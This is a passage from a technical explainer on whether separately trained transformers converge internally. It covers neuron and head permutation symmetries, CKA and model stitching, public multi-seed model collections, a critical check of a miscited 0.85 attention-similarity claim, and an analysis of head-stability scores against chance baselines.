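# Do the middle layers of transformers converge across training runs? Comparing attention patterns, feed-forward activations and stitched models

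## What can be compared between two separately trained transformers

Large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that processes text as a sequence of small fragments and, in most current uses, predicts the next fragment. Their behaviour depends on millions or billions of weights, which are numbers that start out random and that training gradually adjusts to improve the predictions. Two models with the same design but different random starting weights usually score about the same after training. They may still work differently inside, and researchers disagree about whether their middle layers work the same way.

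The answer matters most to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts a person can understand. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. If separate runs learn the same mechanisms, a detailed analysis of one model carries over to others, and researchers might one day look up circuits in something like a periodic table. If every run is different, such manual work is hard to justify and automated methods seem more promising. Published claims about convergence conflict. A January 2026 paper reports that middle-layer attention patterns from different runs have a cosine similarity above 0.85 (a score that reaches 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional). A month later, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared hundreds of small models in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* and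 found that the least stable attention heads were in the middle layers.

### Inside a transformer

A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers that has 768 entries in BERT-Base, a much-studied Google model. The model is a stack of blocks, each with an attention sub-layer followed by a feed-forward sub-layer. Each sub-layer takes the current vectors as input and adds its output to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. After the last block, one more matrix converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

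The number of blocks is the model's depth. GPT-2 small has 12 blocks and GPT-3 has 96. "Middle layers" means the blocks from about one third to two thirds of the way up, so roughly blocks 5 to 8 in GPT-2 small.

Attention is the only route by which information passes from one token to another. Each attention sub-layer consists of several heads (12 in GPT-2 small) that run side by side. A head multiplies the vectors $x$ by a query matrix $W_Q$ and a key matrix $W_K$, takes dot products between the results, and passes these through a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to one. Leaving out a constant scaling factor,

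$$A=\operatorname{softmax}\left(x^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,x\right).$$

The table $A$ is the head's attention pattern for that text. It has one row for each token that receives information and one column for each token that supplies it. In GPT-style models a token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens, while BERT-style models read in both directions. The head then uses the pattern to mix information from the supplying tokens:

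$$h(x)_i = W_O\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_V\,x_j .$$

Elhage and colleagues point out that an attention head performs two separable operations. The pattern $A$ determines which tokens the head moves information from, and the product $W_OW_V$ determines what information it moves.

The feed-forward sub-layer works on each token separately. Its formula is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x+b_{\text{in}})+b_{\text{out}},$$

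where each row of $W_{\text{in}}$, together with its bias, defines one hidden unit or neuron, and $\sigma$ is a fixed curve that lets large positive values through and flattens negative ones. The feed-forward activations are the values that come out of $\sigma$. There are typically four times as many neurons in one such sub-layer as there are entries in the residual stream, and GPT-2 medium, the next size up, has 98,304 neurons in all.

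### What a training run fixes and what it leaves to chance

A training run is one complete training of a model from a random start. Developers choose the model's design, the training text, the number of steps and the optimizer (the rule that turns prediction errors into weight changes). A random number generator determines the rest, and the number that starts it is called the seed. Runs that differ only in this number are also called seeds of the same model.

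The random seed determines the initial weights. In *The MultiBERTs*, for example, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) drew them from a truncated normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. The seed usually also determines the order of the training text, and it can change the training sequences themselves. The training code used in *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) shuffles whole documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so runs with different seeds train on different sequences built from the same documents.

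Many different settings of the weights compute exactly the same function. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) note in *Git Re-Basin* that the seed alone determines which of these equivalent settings a training run reaches.

### Why the numbers do not line up

Take a layer with two inputs, two neurons and one output, and let $\sigma$ keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. In network A, neuron 1 computes $\sigma(x_1-x_2)$ and neuron 2 computes $\sigma(x_1+2x_2-1)$, with output weights of 4 and $-1$. Network B has the same two neurons in the opposite order, with the output weights swapped to match.

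| Input | Neurons 1 and 2 in A | Neurons 1 and 2 in B | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | −4 | −4 |
| (3, 0) | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 10 | 10 |

A and B give the same outputs for these inputs and for every other input. But the values of neuron 1 are 1, 0, 3 in A and 3, 4, 2 in B. Their correlation is −0.98, so someone comparing them would naturally but wrongly conclude that the two networks do nearly opposite things.

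Ainsworth and colleagues show that, in general, if $P$ is a matrix that reorders the neurons of a layer, then replacing $W$ with $PW$, $b$ with $Pb$, and the next layer's weights $W_{\text{next}}$ with $W_{\text{next}}P^{\top}$ leaves the network's function unchanged. They count about $10^{3498}$ such reorderings for a plain network with three layers of 512 neurons. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) explains that each feed-forward sub-layer in a transformer has its own independent set. Reordering accounts for most of the ways to change the neurons without changing the function. Because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, a rotation that mixed two neurons would change which values fall below zero, and this would change the function.

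Attention heads can also be reordered without changing the output. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) explains that this is because an attention sub-layer's output is a sum over its heads. A block with 12 heads has about 479 million possible orders. Within each head, one can also multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix and cancel the effect in the key matrix, and the same is true of the value and output matrices. Some ways of encoding token positions restrict this, but in general the raw query, key and value vectors of two runs are not comparable.

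Attention patterns can be compared between runs once the heads are matched. Changes inside a head that cancel out leave its pattern $A$ unchanged, and the rows and columns of $A$ correspond to the tokens of the text, which are the same in both runs. Bali and colleagues compare patterns for this reason. However, a perfect one-to-one matching of heads may not exist, even between models that compute the same thing. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) observes that heads decompose linearly, so two heads with the same pattern in one model can contribute shares $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ of what a single head contributes in another.

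Of the three, the residual stream has the least fixed coordinates. Every sub-layer reads from it and writes to it through a matrix, so one can rotate the whole stream, rotate those matrices to compensate, and get the same outputs from entirely different internal values. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tests this on a real model. The usual normalisation step depends slightly on the choice of coordinates, so they first replaced it with one that does not, then applied random rotations. The test loss stayed at about 3.02 nats, changing by much less than it does between two random seeds.

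That result is about what the trained model computes, and it does not make the model's coordinates wholly arbitrary. In the same work, a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model had 20 to 60 coordinates, out of 1,280, that reached extreme values. An arbitrary rotation would have spread those values across many coordinates. The work provisionally attributes them to Adam, the standard optimizer, which rescales the update of each weight separately. A follow-up post on the forum LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains that if you rotate a network's parameters, train it with plain gradient descent and then undo the rotation, you get the same model as you would have without rotating, but with Adam you get a different one. Some coordinates are therefore special within a run. However, coordinate 300 of one run need not correspond to coordinate 300 of another,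 so a comparison has to use either a score that ignores rotation or a map fitted between the two streams.

### Four meanings of "convergent"

Convergence should mean that separately trained models agree on a specified object, under a specified measure, more than unrelated objects would. The baseline is needed because even heads that behave very differently can score well above zero. On a two-token text in a GPT-style model, the first token can attend only to itself. If the second token attends entirely to the first token in one head and entirely to itself in another, the two heads' patterns still have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

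Four objects come up in this literature, and it is easy to slide from one to another:

- the same outputs, meaning that both models give the same probabilities to the next token;
- the same information up to a linear map, meaning that a fixed matrix can turn the activations of one model into those of the other;
- the same attention to tokens overall, meaning that the patterns agree once one adds up all the heads of a layer;
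- the same individual heads and neurons, meaning that each part of one model has a close counterpart in the other.

Gurnee and colleagues similarly distinguish functional, algorithmic, representational and implementation universality. Same outputs, same information and same individual parts correspond fairly well to functional, representational and implementation universality, respectively. Overall attention has no obvious place in their scheme. None of the four comparisons above directly tests algorithmic universality, which is whether two models go through the same computational steps.

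Models with equal scores can still give different outputs. van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy was generally consistent across models of the same size trained from different seeds, but agreement on individual multiple-choice answers settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full output probabilities of models from the same collection. Between about steps 256 and 2,000 of training, the models' predictions moved apart while every model improved. The larger models' predictions later became more similar again, but those of the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started.

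Two models can also have the same outputs and the same overall attention without having any heads in common. Suppose that, at a given token, one head in run A puts all its weight on the previous token and another puts all its weight on the first token of the text, while two heads in run B each split their weight evenly between those two tokens. If all four heads have the same $W_OW_V$, and so move the same information, their summed output is identical in both runs, as is everything downstream. Yet the attention pattern of each head in A has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with that of either head in B. Conversely, two heads can have identical attention patterns but different $W_OW_V$, in which case they match on every attention measure while passing different information to the rest of the model.

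In real models too, some components match across seeds better than others. In GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and colleagues found that only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons passed their threshold for having a counterpart in the other seeds, though the seeds share a design and a training corpus. Bali and colleagues found that attention heads in the middle layers matched poorly across runs, while the residual stream was comparatively stable across the same runs.

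Tests of whether two runs hold the same information differ in strictness. van der Wal and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to recover seven linguistic properties, such as part of speech, from the activations, and the results were similar across seeds. This shows that the seeds hold comparable amounts of information about those properties. But each seed got its own probe, which drew on all layers at once, so the result doesn't show whether a single matrix could map one run's middle-layer activations onto another's. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is among the stricter tests. It scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same inputs, ignoring rotation and overall scale. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) object in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* that CKA counts everything in the activations, useful or not. For example,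 adding a thousand coordinates of random noise to a model's activations lowers the score, even though the model has lost nothing it needs.

Their preferred alternative is stitching. The experimenter feeds the lower layers of one trained model into the upper layers of another through a small added map, the stitching layer, and adjusts only this map. The stitching penalty is the loss or error of the combined model minus that of the intact model that supplies the upper layers. Some map is necessary even between networks that compute the same function. If we connect the neurons of network B in the table directly to the output weights of network A, the input (2, 1) gives 11 instead of the 1 that both originals give. A map that swaps the two numbers fixes this. For image networks that differed only in their random start, Bansal and colleagues report CKA scores that could fall to 0 where the stitching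 penalty was at most 3% in error. A low penalty shows that the lower layers supply information the upper layers can use, but not that the two models carry the same information.

### Public sets of repeated runs

Repeating a training run takes a lot of compute. Sellam and colleagues say each of theirs took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. Much of the work on seeds therefore uses a few public collections of models. One of the three relevant here is from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2021). It is named after the center's training code, Mistral, which is unrelated to the French company.

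| Collection | Models | Runs | Training | Saved checkpoints | What varies between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyPythias | GPT-style, with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters | 10 per size | The Pile, 143,000 steps | 154 per run | Initial weights and batch composition |
| MultiBERTs | BERT-Base, 12 blocks, width 768 | 25 | BooksCorpus and English Wikipedia, 2 million steps | The final model of each run, plus 28 earlier ones for 5 runs | Initial weights and data order |
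| Mistral GPT-2 | GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and medium (355 million) | 5 per size | OpenWebText, 400,000 steps | 610 per run | Random seed; the announcement does not specify data order |

Runs in PolyPythias and the MultiBERTs differ in both initial weights and training data order, so either could cause a difference between two runs. Unlike GPT-style models, the MultiBERTs also attend to tokens both before and after each position, so findings about their attention may not hold for GPT-style models.

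Some runs in these collections had training problems. In PolyPythias, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model had sudden loss spikes and ended with unusually low accuracy. Fehlauer and colleagues used seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so their results at that size include seed 3. Early attempts at the Stanford runs kept crashing because values inside the attention computation overflowed the 16-bit number format. Stanford CRFM fixed the crashes with higher precision and an extra scaling step, but warned that many of the finished runs might still have "structural flaws". Its *Download Models* page lists the ten models by name, from Alias to Expanse for the small ones and from Arwen to Eowyn for the medium ones.

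All three collections are small by current standards. A set of ten 7-billion-parameter runs by Madaan and colleagues, based on the Llama 2 design, would be a far better test of whether any of this holds at scale, but its checkpoints were not public when van der Wal and colleagues mentioned it in their 2025 paper.

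## Checking the source of the claim about middle layers

The claim that middle-layer attention patterns reach a cosine similarity of 0.85 or more across training runs comes from *Neural Organ Transplantation (NOT)* by Al-Zuraiqi (2026), a paper about moving trained layers from one language model into another. The paper also states that feed-forward activations are more similar still. It cites *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* by Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) for both claims, and neither is a result of its own experiments.

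That source can't support the claim because Csiszárik and colleagues studied only convolutional networks, an older design for images that slides small filters across a picture. These networks have no attention heads, so there are no attention patterns to compare, and they lack a transformer's feed-forward sub-layers. In their limitations section, Csiszárik and colleagues describe the study as "restricted to well-established convolutional architectures". Across the main text and appendix, they mention a transformer only in a sentence about the work of Bansal and colleagues.

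The citation is wrong, but the claim could still be true, or the cited paper could show something close to it. For example, it might show that the middle layers of image networks are especially alike, which would make the claim about transformers more plausible.

### What the cited paper measured

Csiszárik and colleagues used three network designs. Tiny-10 is a simple ten-layer network, and ResNet-20 is a deeper one whose blocks add their outputs to a running total, much as a transformer's do. They trained both on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes. They trained the third, Inception V1, to recognise 40 attributes of faces in CelebA, a set of about 200,000 pictures of celebrities. For each design, they took pairs of networks that differed in initial weights and the order of the training images, and stitched them together at the same layer.

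Their stitching layer was affine, meaning it multiplied the activations by a matrix and added a constant vector. They fitted it in two ways. Direct matching makes the layer reproduce the second network's activations as closely as possible, while task-loss matching makes the stitched network's outputs agree with the second network's. They usually report relative accuracy, which is the stitched network's accuracy divided by that of the second network, which supplies the upper layers.

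Task-loss matching gave nearly perfect accuracy on ResNet-20 and worked reasonably well on Tiny-10. Stitching ResNet-20 straight after the first convolution gave the worst result, but still kept 80% of the original accuracy. Direct matching did much worse, and its accuracy collapsed at several layers, though it worked fairly well on most of Tiny-10 and from the first residual block of ResNet-20 to about the middle. Joining two ResNet-20 networks with no map gave an average cross-entropy of 4.69 between the joined network's outputs and the second network's, compared with 2.30 for guessing all ten classes with equal probability.

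The lower layers of one image network can therefore provide input to the upper layers of another, but two of the paper's experiments show that the activations need not be alike. In the first, Csiszárik and colleagues took the map from direct matching at layer 3 of Tiny-10 and trained it further on the task loss. The stitched network improved while the CKA between the mapped activations and their targets fell. In the second, they stitched a trained ResNet to itself and trained the map to lower CKA without losing accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7, and accuracy barely changed.

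The paper's closest numbers to 0.85 are its average CKA scores after stitching, 0.922 for ResNet and 0.883 for Tiny-10. CKA is a kind of cosine similarity. To compute it, one tabulates how similar each network's activations are for every pair of images, centers each table, and takes the cosine between the two networks' tables. But these scores describe convolutional activations after a fitted map has brought them closer together, and they are averages over all layers, so they don't isolate the middle layers.

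The cited paper doesn't support the second half of the claim, about feed-forward activations, either. Its closest experiment tests how far the map between two networks' neurons can be simplified. Csiszárik and colleagues penalised the entries of the map's matrix so that more of them became zero, which pushes the map towards pairing each neuron with only a few others. Once 80 to 90% of the entries were zero, the accuracy of direct matching dropped sharply, while task-loss matching still found a usable map. They conclude that one can't usually relate two networks just by pairing off their neurons.

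### Whether middle layers match best in image networks

Al-Zuraiqi also credits two other papers with finding that middle layers match best: *Convergent Learning* by Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), often cited as 2016 after its conference publication, and the stitching paper by Bansal and colleagues. Neither found this, and the Inception V1 results in Csiszárik and colleagues don't show it either. Those results cover stitching at nine successive modules between two networks trained on CelebA. Averaged in groups of three, the relative accuracies are:

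| Where the two networks join | Direct matching | Task-loss matching |
|---|---|---|
| First three modules | 99.20% | 99.86% |
| Middle three modules | 99.02% | 99.87% |
| Last three modules | 99.59% | 100.05% |

The scale is narrower than it looks, because always guessing the more common answer for each attribute would already score 87.63%. The middle modules come last under direct matching and nearly tie with the first three under task-loss matching. Differences this small, from one pair of networks, aren't enough to conclude that the middle is worse, but there is no sign that it's better. When the lower layers came from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects and animals, relative accuracy under task-loss matching declined steadily from 99.77% at the first module to 97.02% at the last, again with no peak in the middle.

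Li and colleagues found nearly the opposite of what the citation attributes to them. They trained four networks on ImageNet from different random starts. All four were based on AlexNet, an early image network with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, and their accuracies fell between 58.65% and 58.84%. For every unit (one filter's output) in one network, they looked for the unit in the same layer of another network whose activations correlated with it most strongly across the validation images.

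In the first convolutional layer, 17% of units had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third and 92% in the fourth, then dropped to 75% in the fifth. Matching worked worst in the fourth convolutional layer, which is the middle of the eight-layer network. Li and colleagues themselves describe a middle region where matching is more difficult. They also repeated the matching with mutual information, which can pick up relationships that correlation misses, and got qualitatively the same results.

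A unit with no single counterpart might still be a combination of several units in the other network. To test this, Li and colleagues trained linear maps, which they call mapping layers, to predict one network's activations from the other's. With no penalty on the size of the map's weights, the prediction error rose from 0.170 in the first layer to 0.478 in the fourth and 0.484 in the fifth. The errors in the fourth and fifth layers were about the same under the heaviest penalty, which pushes the weights towards zero, so the unpenalised maps for those layers had learned very little.

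This part of their evidence is hard to interpret because the high errors in Li's deeper layers may partly reflect bad optimisation. Csiszárik and colleagues say that Li's group restricted these experiments to the shallowest layers because training got stuck in poor solutions. In fact, Li and colleagues trained maps for all five layers but pursued only the first two, because the others did badly for reasons they did not fully understand. Csiszárik and colleagues avoided the problem by starting from the exact least-squares solution, and their maps worked at much greater depth, although in different networks. The one-to-one matching involves no trained map, so it doesn't have this problem, and its result contradicts the citation most directly.

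Bansal and colleagues report low stitching penalties at every layer, and they single out the early layers as similar across different training methods.

### What the transplantation experiments test

The transplantation experiments might still seem to support the claim indirectly, because they take layers from the middle of a model and get them to work elsewhere. Al-Zuraiqi used three GPT-style models: GPT-2 small, TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with about 20 billion. The procedure has four steps:

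1. Copy three consecutive blocks, starting about a third of the way up the model. These are the donor layers.
2. Place them directly between the model's token embedding and its output matrix, and train only these three blocks on new text.
3. Put them into a recipient model in place of three of its blocks, at a chosen depth.
4. Fine-tune the inserted blocks together with one neighbouring block on each side.

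A variant of the last two steps adds a trainable linear map at each end of the donor and leaves the neighbouring blocks alone.

None of this tests whether two training runs converge. That would take a donor and a recipient trained separately from different random starts, and Al-Zuraiqi describes no such pair. He uses one pre-trained model for each design, so the donor layers begin with the same internal coordinates as the model around them. The experiment called checkpoint transfer compares the donor's performance before saving with its performance after reloading. GPT-2's perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, was 17.33 both times. This shows that the file stores the weights correctly.

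Even with independently trained models, the fine-tuning in the last step would be a problem, because it lets the inserted blocks and their neighbours change until they fit. Bansal and colleagues object to fine-tuning in general for this reason, and they found that it can fail to distinguish a trained network from a random one.

GPT-2 did best with the donor at position 1, with a perplexity of 3.50, and worst at position 10, with 9.58, so the results by depth don't favour the middle either. Al-Zuraiqi suggests early positions suit the donor because it learned to work on token embeddings, and early blocks receive vectors that are still close to those. That seems sensible, but it also means the second step had turned the donor into something other than a middle layer.

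The perplexities themselves may also be wrong. The best values for TinyLlama and GPT-OSS are both 1.00, which would mean the models predicted practically every token of the test text with certainty. No language model can do this on ordinary text it hasn't seen, so there is probably an error in the evaluation or an overlap between training and test text.

Al-Zuraiqi does give a theoretical reason why similarity would matter for transplantation. The proposition is that if the representations at two layers have a cosine similarity of at least $1-\epsilon$, then some linear map turns one into the other with a relative error of at most $\epsilon$. It concerns the vectors in the residual stream, so a figure for attention patterns would not satisfy its condition. The bound is also too optimistic. If two vectors have a cosine similarity of $c$, rescaling one to fit the other as well as possible leaves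 a relative error of

$$\sqrt{1-c^2}.$$

For $c=0.85$ this is 0.53, but the proposition gives 0.15. A full matrix can do better than rescaling if the mismatch can be predicted from the input vector, but a high cosine similarity doesn't guarantee that it can be.

### Other possible sources of the figure

The number might have come from a different paper and been attributed to the wrong one. Two papers in the reference list of Csiszárik and colleagues look like candidates. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (2020) uses several similarity measures to compare attention between different pre-trained models, with two sizes each of BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet. On one of the measures, layers at the same relative depth in the two GPT-2 models had similar attention. Since those models differ in size, this doesn't show how much two runs of the same model would agree.

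*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), which introduced CKA as a way to compare networks, is closer in design. It includes ten transformer encoders (45 pairs) with the same architecture and different random starts. The paper checks whether a layer in one network is most similar to the corresponding layer in another, and all the similarity scores it examines passed this basic check on these models. However, it compares activations in and around the attention and feed-forward sub-layers, not attention patterns, so it isn't a source for the claim either.

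The figure has no other known source. The public listing for Al-Zuraiqi shows the 20 January 2026 version and no revisions.

Even a genuine measurement of 0.85 could come from heads with little in common. Suppose that two heads each put three quarters of their weight on the first token of a text, and that each puts the remaining quarter on a single token which the other ignores. The cosine similarity between those two rows of weights is

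$$\frac{0.75^2}{0.75^2+0.25^2}=0.90,$$

although the heads agree about nothing except the first token.

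## Matching attention heads between training runs

Anyone with several training runs of the same model can measure what the 0.85 figure describes. Bali and colleagues did this for small GPT-style models, and they knew of no earlier work that compared individual heads across seeds in such models. They found that middle-layer heads are the least stable, which counts against the claim that middle layers converge. It's harder to tell from the scores whether runs share the same heads, because two heads with little in common can also score well on this measure.

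### How the score works

Heads have no fixed order, so researchers must match them between runs before comparing them. Bali and colleagues choose one run $m$ as the anchor and, for each of its heads, look for the best match in every other run $n$.

Take head $h$ of the anchor and a candidate $k$ from the same layer of run $n$. Both models read a prompt $p$, which gives two attention patterns of the same size. Writing out each pattern row by row turns it into one long list of numbers, and the similarity of the two heads on that prompt is the cosine between the lists:

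$$s_{hk}(p)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}A^{m}_{h,ij}(p)\,A^{n}_{k,ij}(p)}{\lVert A^{m}_{h}(p)\rVert\;\lVert A^{n}_{k}(p)\rVert}.$$

Attention weights are never negative, so this lies between 0 and 1. The next step averages it over the set of prompts $\mathcal P$:

$$\bar s_{hk}^{(m,n)}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal P}s_{hk}(p).$$

The head stability of $h$ is the score of its best candidate in each other run, averaged over those runs:

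$$S_h=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\;\max_{k}\;\bar s_{hk}^{(m,n)}.$$

Suppose two other runs have three candidates each. If the averages are 0.42, 0.55 and 0.81 in one run and 0.60, 0.63 and 0.58 in the other, the head's stability is (0.81 + 0.63)/2 = 0.72. A layer's stability is the mean over its heads.

Several heads of the anchor may share one partner. Bali and colleagues count this as an advantage because it avoids solving for the best one-to-one pairing. Sharing also makes sense because one head in a model can perform the functions of two in another. But it makes the result depend on which run is the anchor. Suppose run A has two heads that attend to the previous token, while run B has one such head and one that attends to the first token. With A as the anchor, both of its heads have a perfect match in B, but with B as the anchor, its first-token head has no perfect match in A.

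Bali and colleagues trained 1,210 models across 26 architectures. Twenty-four of these architectures combine 2, 4 or 8 layers with 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without feed-forward sub-layers, and with either the Adam or AdamW optimizer. The team trained each of them 50 times on 2 billion tokens from C4, a web corpus. The other two are the 12-layer GPT-2 small with either optimizer, each trained five times on 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText.

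The prompts were 100 unfinished passages of 15 to 80 tokens that GPT-5.2 wrote in many genres, from diary entries to bits of code.

The main results use a single anchor for each architecture, which limits the sample. Fifty runs give only 49 comparisons, all with the same model, out of 1,225 possible pairs, and GPT-2 small has only four. Training was also short, at about 300 billion tokens for the Pythia models, so some heads in these small models may not have finished specialising.

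### Results by depth

In the model with 8 layers and 8 heads per layer, trained with Adam, layer 1 has a stability of about 1.0 and layer 5 about 0.70. The early and late layers are more stable than the ones between them. In the models with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer lies at a relative depth between 0.4 and 0.8, where 1 is the last layer. That range extends well past the middle third, so "middle" is a slightly loose description. The evidence for this pattern comes from only ten of the 26 architectures, because a 2-layer model has no middle and a 4-layer model barely has one. The gap between the most and least stable layers is wider in deeper models.

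The dip remained when Bali and colleagues repeated the matching with candidates from every layer, so it isn't simply a result of the same head appearing in different layers in different runs. Scores rose slightly, as they must with more candidates. Most heads still had their best match in the same layer of the other run, though in the middle of the model more of the matches were in neighbouring layers. If matches in an 8-layer model were random, only one in eight would be in the same layer. The runs therefore resemble each other layer by layer, but this doesn't show whether individual heads correspond or whether each layer just has a typical style of attention.

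Another analysis in the paper supports the same conclusion. It describes each head by the distances between its outputs for different prompts, then places the heads of all architectures on one map. Heads from the same relative depth end up close together, whatever model they come from.

Prompt length and the number of heads per layer also affect the scores. Bali and colleagues took 20 passages of 50 words and cut them to 40, 30, 20, 10 and 5 words. Stability fell sharply as the prompts got longer, especially in the middle layers. The gap between the most and least stable layers was somewhat larger with 8 heads per layer than with 16.

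Stability also clearly depended on the optimizer. AdamW is a version of Adam with weight decay, which pulls the weights slightly towards zero at every step. Using it instead of Adam raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without feed-forward sub-layers, usually with almost no change in perplexity. The least stable layer stayed in about the same place. In the 12-layer comparison, however, the published learning rate for AdamW is twice that for Adam (0.0001 against 0.00005), so weight decay may not be the only cause there. The smaller models used one learning rate throughout, so this doesn't affect them.

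Bali and colleagues tried weight decay because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. They report the correlation between query weight size and stability for every architecture. In the 2-layer models it is uninformative, since two points always lie on a straight line and the correlation is therefore exactly 1 or −1. In the 18 deeper architectures it is always negative, but ranges from −0.03 to −0.96.

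The dip would hardly matter if the unstable heads did nothing important, so the study zeroed the output of one head at a time and recorded how much perplexity rose on the 100 prompts. It correlated this rise with head stability within each layer. The correlations tend to become more negative towards the top of the model, which would mean that the heads without a counterpart are the more important ones in later layers, though I wouldn't rely much on this result.

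The study describes the correlations as small and noisy. With eight heads in a layer, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 in absolute value to be distinguishable from chance. The residual stream matched better across runs than the heads that write to it.

### What a score of 0.70 or 0.85 can mean

A stability of 0.70 sounds like fairly good agreement. Whether it is depends on what unrelated heads would score, and a shared habit of attending to the first token can already make that score high. If two heads each put a share $q$ of their attention on the first token, and the rest on a single later token that the other ignores, the cosine for that row is

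$$\frac{q^2}{q^2+(1-q)^2}.$$

For $q=0.8$ this is 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94. It climbs quickly with the share:

| Attention on the first token | Cosine if the heads share nothing else |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.84 |
| 80% | 0.94 |
| 90% | 0.99 |

Two heads can have a cosine similarity of about 0.70 if each puts 60% of its attention on the first token, or about 0.85 if each puts 70% there, even if the rest goes to different tokens. The similarity is higher when each head spreads the rest over more tokens. If each head divides its remaining 40% equally among four tokens of its own, the cosine is 0.36/0.40 = 0.90.

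Heads like this are common. Trained language models tend to put a lot of attention on the first token whatever the text is, a pattern known as an attention sink. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) found that attention to the first token was the most pronounced pattern in 43% to 78% of heads in models with about a billion active parameters. The proportion may be lower in the much smaller models of Bali and colleagues.

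Flattening the pattern into one list adds to the problem, because sharply focused rows count for more than diffuse ones. A row with all its weight on one token contributes 1 to the squared length of the list, while a row spread evenly over 20 tokens contributes 0.05. If two heads put all their attention on the first token in 30 rows of a 40-token prompt, and each puts all of it on a different token from the other in the remaining ten, their cosine similarity is 30/40 = 0.75, even though they disagree in all ten of those rows.

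The effect of prompt length probably has a similar explanation, at least in part. In a GPT-style model, the first token can attend only to itself, the second has two options, and so on. If two heads each pick one allowed token at random in every row, they agree in row $i$ with probability $1/i$, and their expected cosine over $n$ tokens is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n\right).$$

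This is 0.46 for 5 tokens and 0.09 for 50. Even random heads would therefore look much less stable on longer prompts. The drop that Bali and colleagues measured could include a real loss of agreement, but the raw scores can't separate that from the effect of prompt length.

Taking the best match also raises the similarity scores. If the similarities of unrelated heads were independent and normally distributed around 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the best of 8 would average 0.74 and the best of 16 would average 0.78. Averaging over 49 runs doesn't remove this increase, because every run contributes its own maximum. The increase may also explain why models with 16 heads per layer had a smaller gap between their best and worst layers.

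Bali and colleagues don't report how much stability to expect by chance. The closest measure in their study is "commonness", the average similarity between a head and the other heads in its layer of the same run. Heads within an early or late layer were more alike than heads within a middle layer. The researchers interpret this as a finding about the middle heads, which are the most distinctive as well as the least stable. But it also means that the stability expected by chance is probably lower in the middle layers, since a head from an early layer can closely match one in another run just by being typical of its layer.

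The floors affect how to interpret the main result, the dip in stability in the middle layers. Suppose a late layer has a stability of 0.95 and a hypothetical floor of 0.90, while a middle layer has a stability of 0.70 and a hypothetical floor of 0.40. Both scores are halfway between their floor and a perfect score, so the dip in the raw scores would not be evidence that the middle layer converges less.

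Sharper attention patterns could also produce the dip. Larger query weights widen the gaps between attention scores before the softmax, which sharpens the pattern. If one head gives token a a score of 2 and token b a score of 0, and another head gives the reverse, their attention splits 0.88 to 0.12 and 0.12 to 0.88, with a cosine of 0.27. Halving the query weights changes the splits to 0.73 to 0.27 and the reverse, which raises the cosine to 0.65 even though the heads still favor opposite tokens. If weight decay shrinks the query weights, it could raise stability in the same way without making the runs learn more similar heads. That would fit both the negative correlation with query weights and the benefit of AdamW, but so would the study's explanation that uncontrolled weight growth makes runs diverge.

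A fairer baseline would be easy to compute from the same models. Since stability uses each head's best match in another run, one could find the head's best match among the *other* heads in its own layer and run, then see how much higher the score across runs is. One could also give the two models different prompts of equal length. Any remaining similarity would come from patterns that don't depend on the content, such as attending mostly to the first token.

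Without a baseline for chance agreement, the score of 0.70 in layer 5 shows only that even the best-matched heads there agree less than 0.85 on average. The claim that middle-layer patterns generally exceed 0.85 is therefore wrong for at least this model and these prompts. The results also don't support the idea that the middle layers agree best. It is still unclear whether they converge less than other layers after correcting for chance agreement.

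### Following one kind of head from seed to seed

Another approach is to define a head by what it does and look for it in every run. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, does this for previous-token heads, which attend from each token to the one just before it. The score for a head on a sentence of $n$ tokens is its average attention one step back:

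$$R_h=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}A_{i,i-1}.$$

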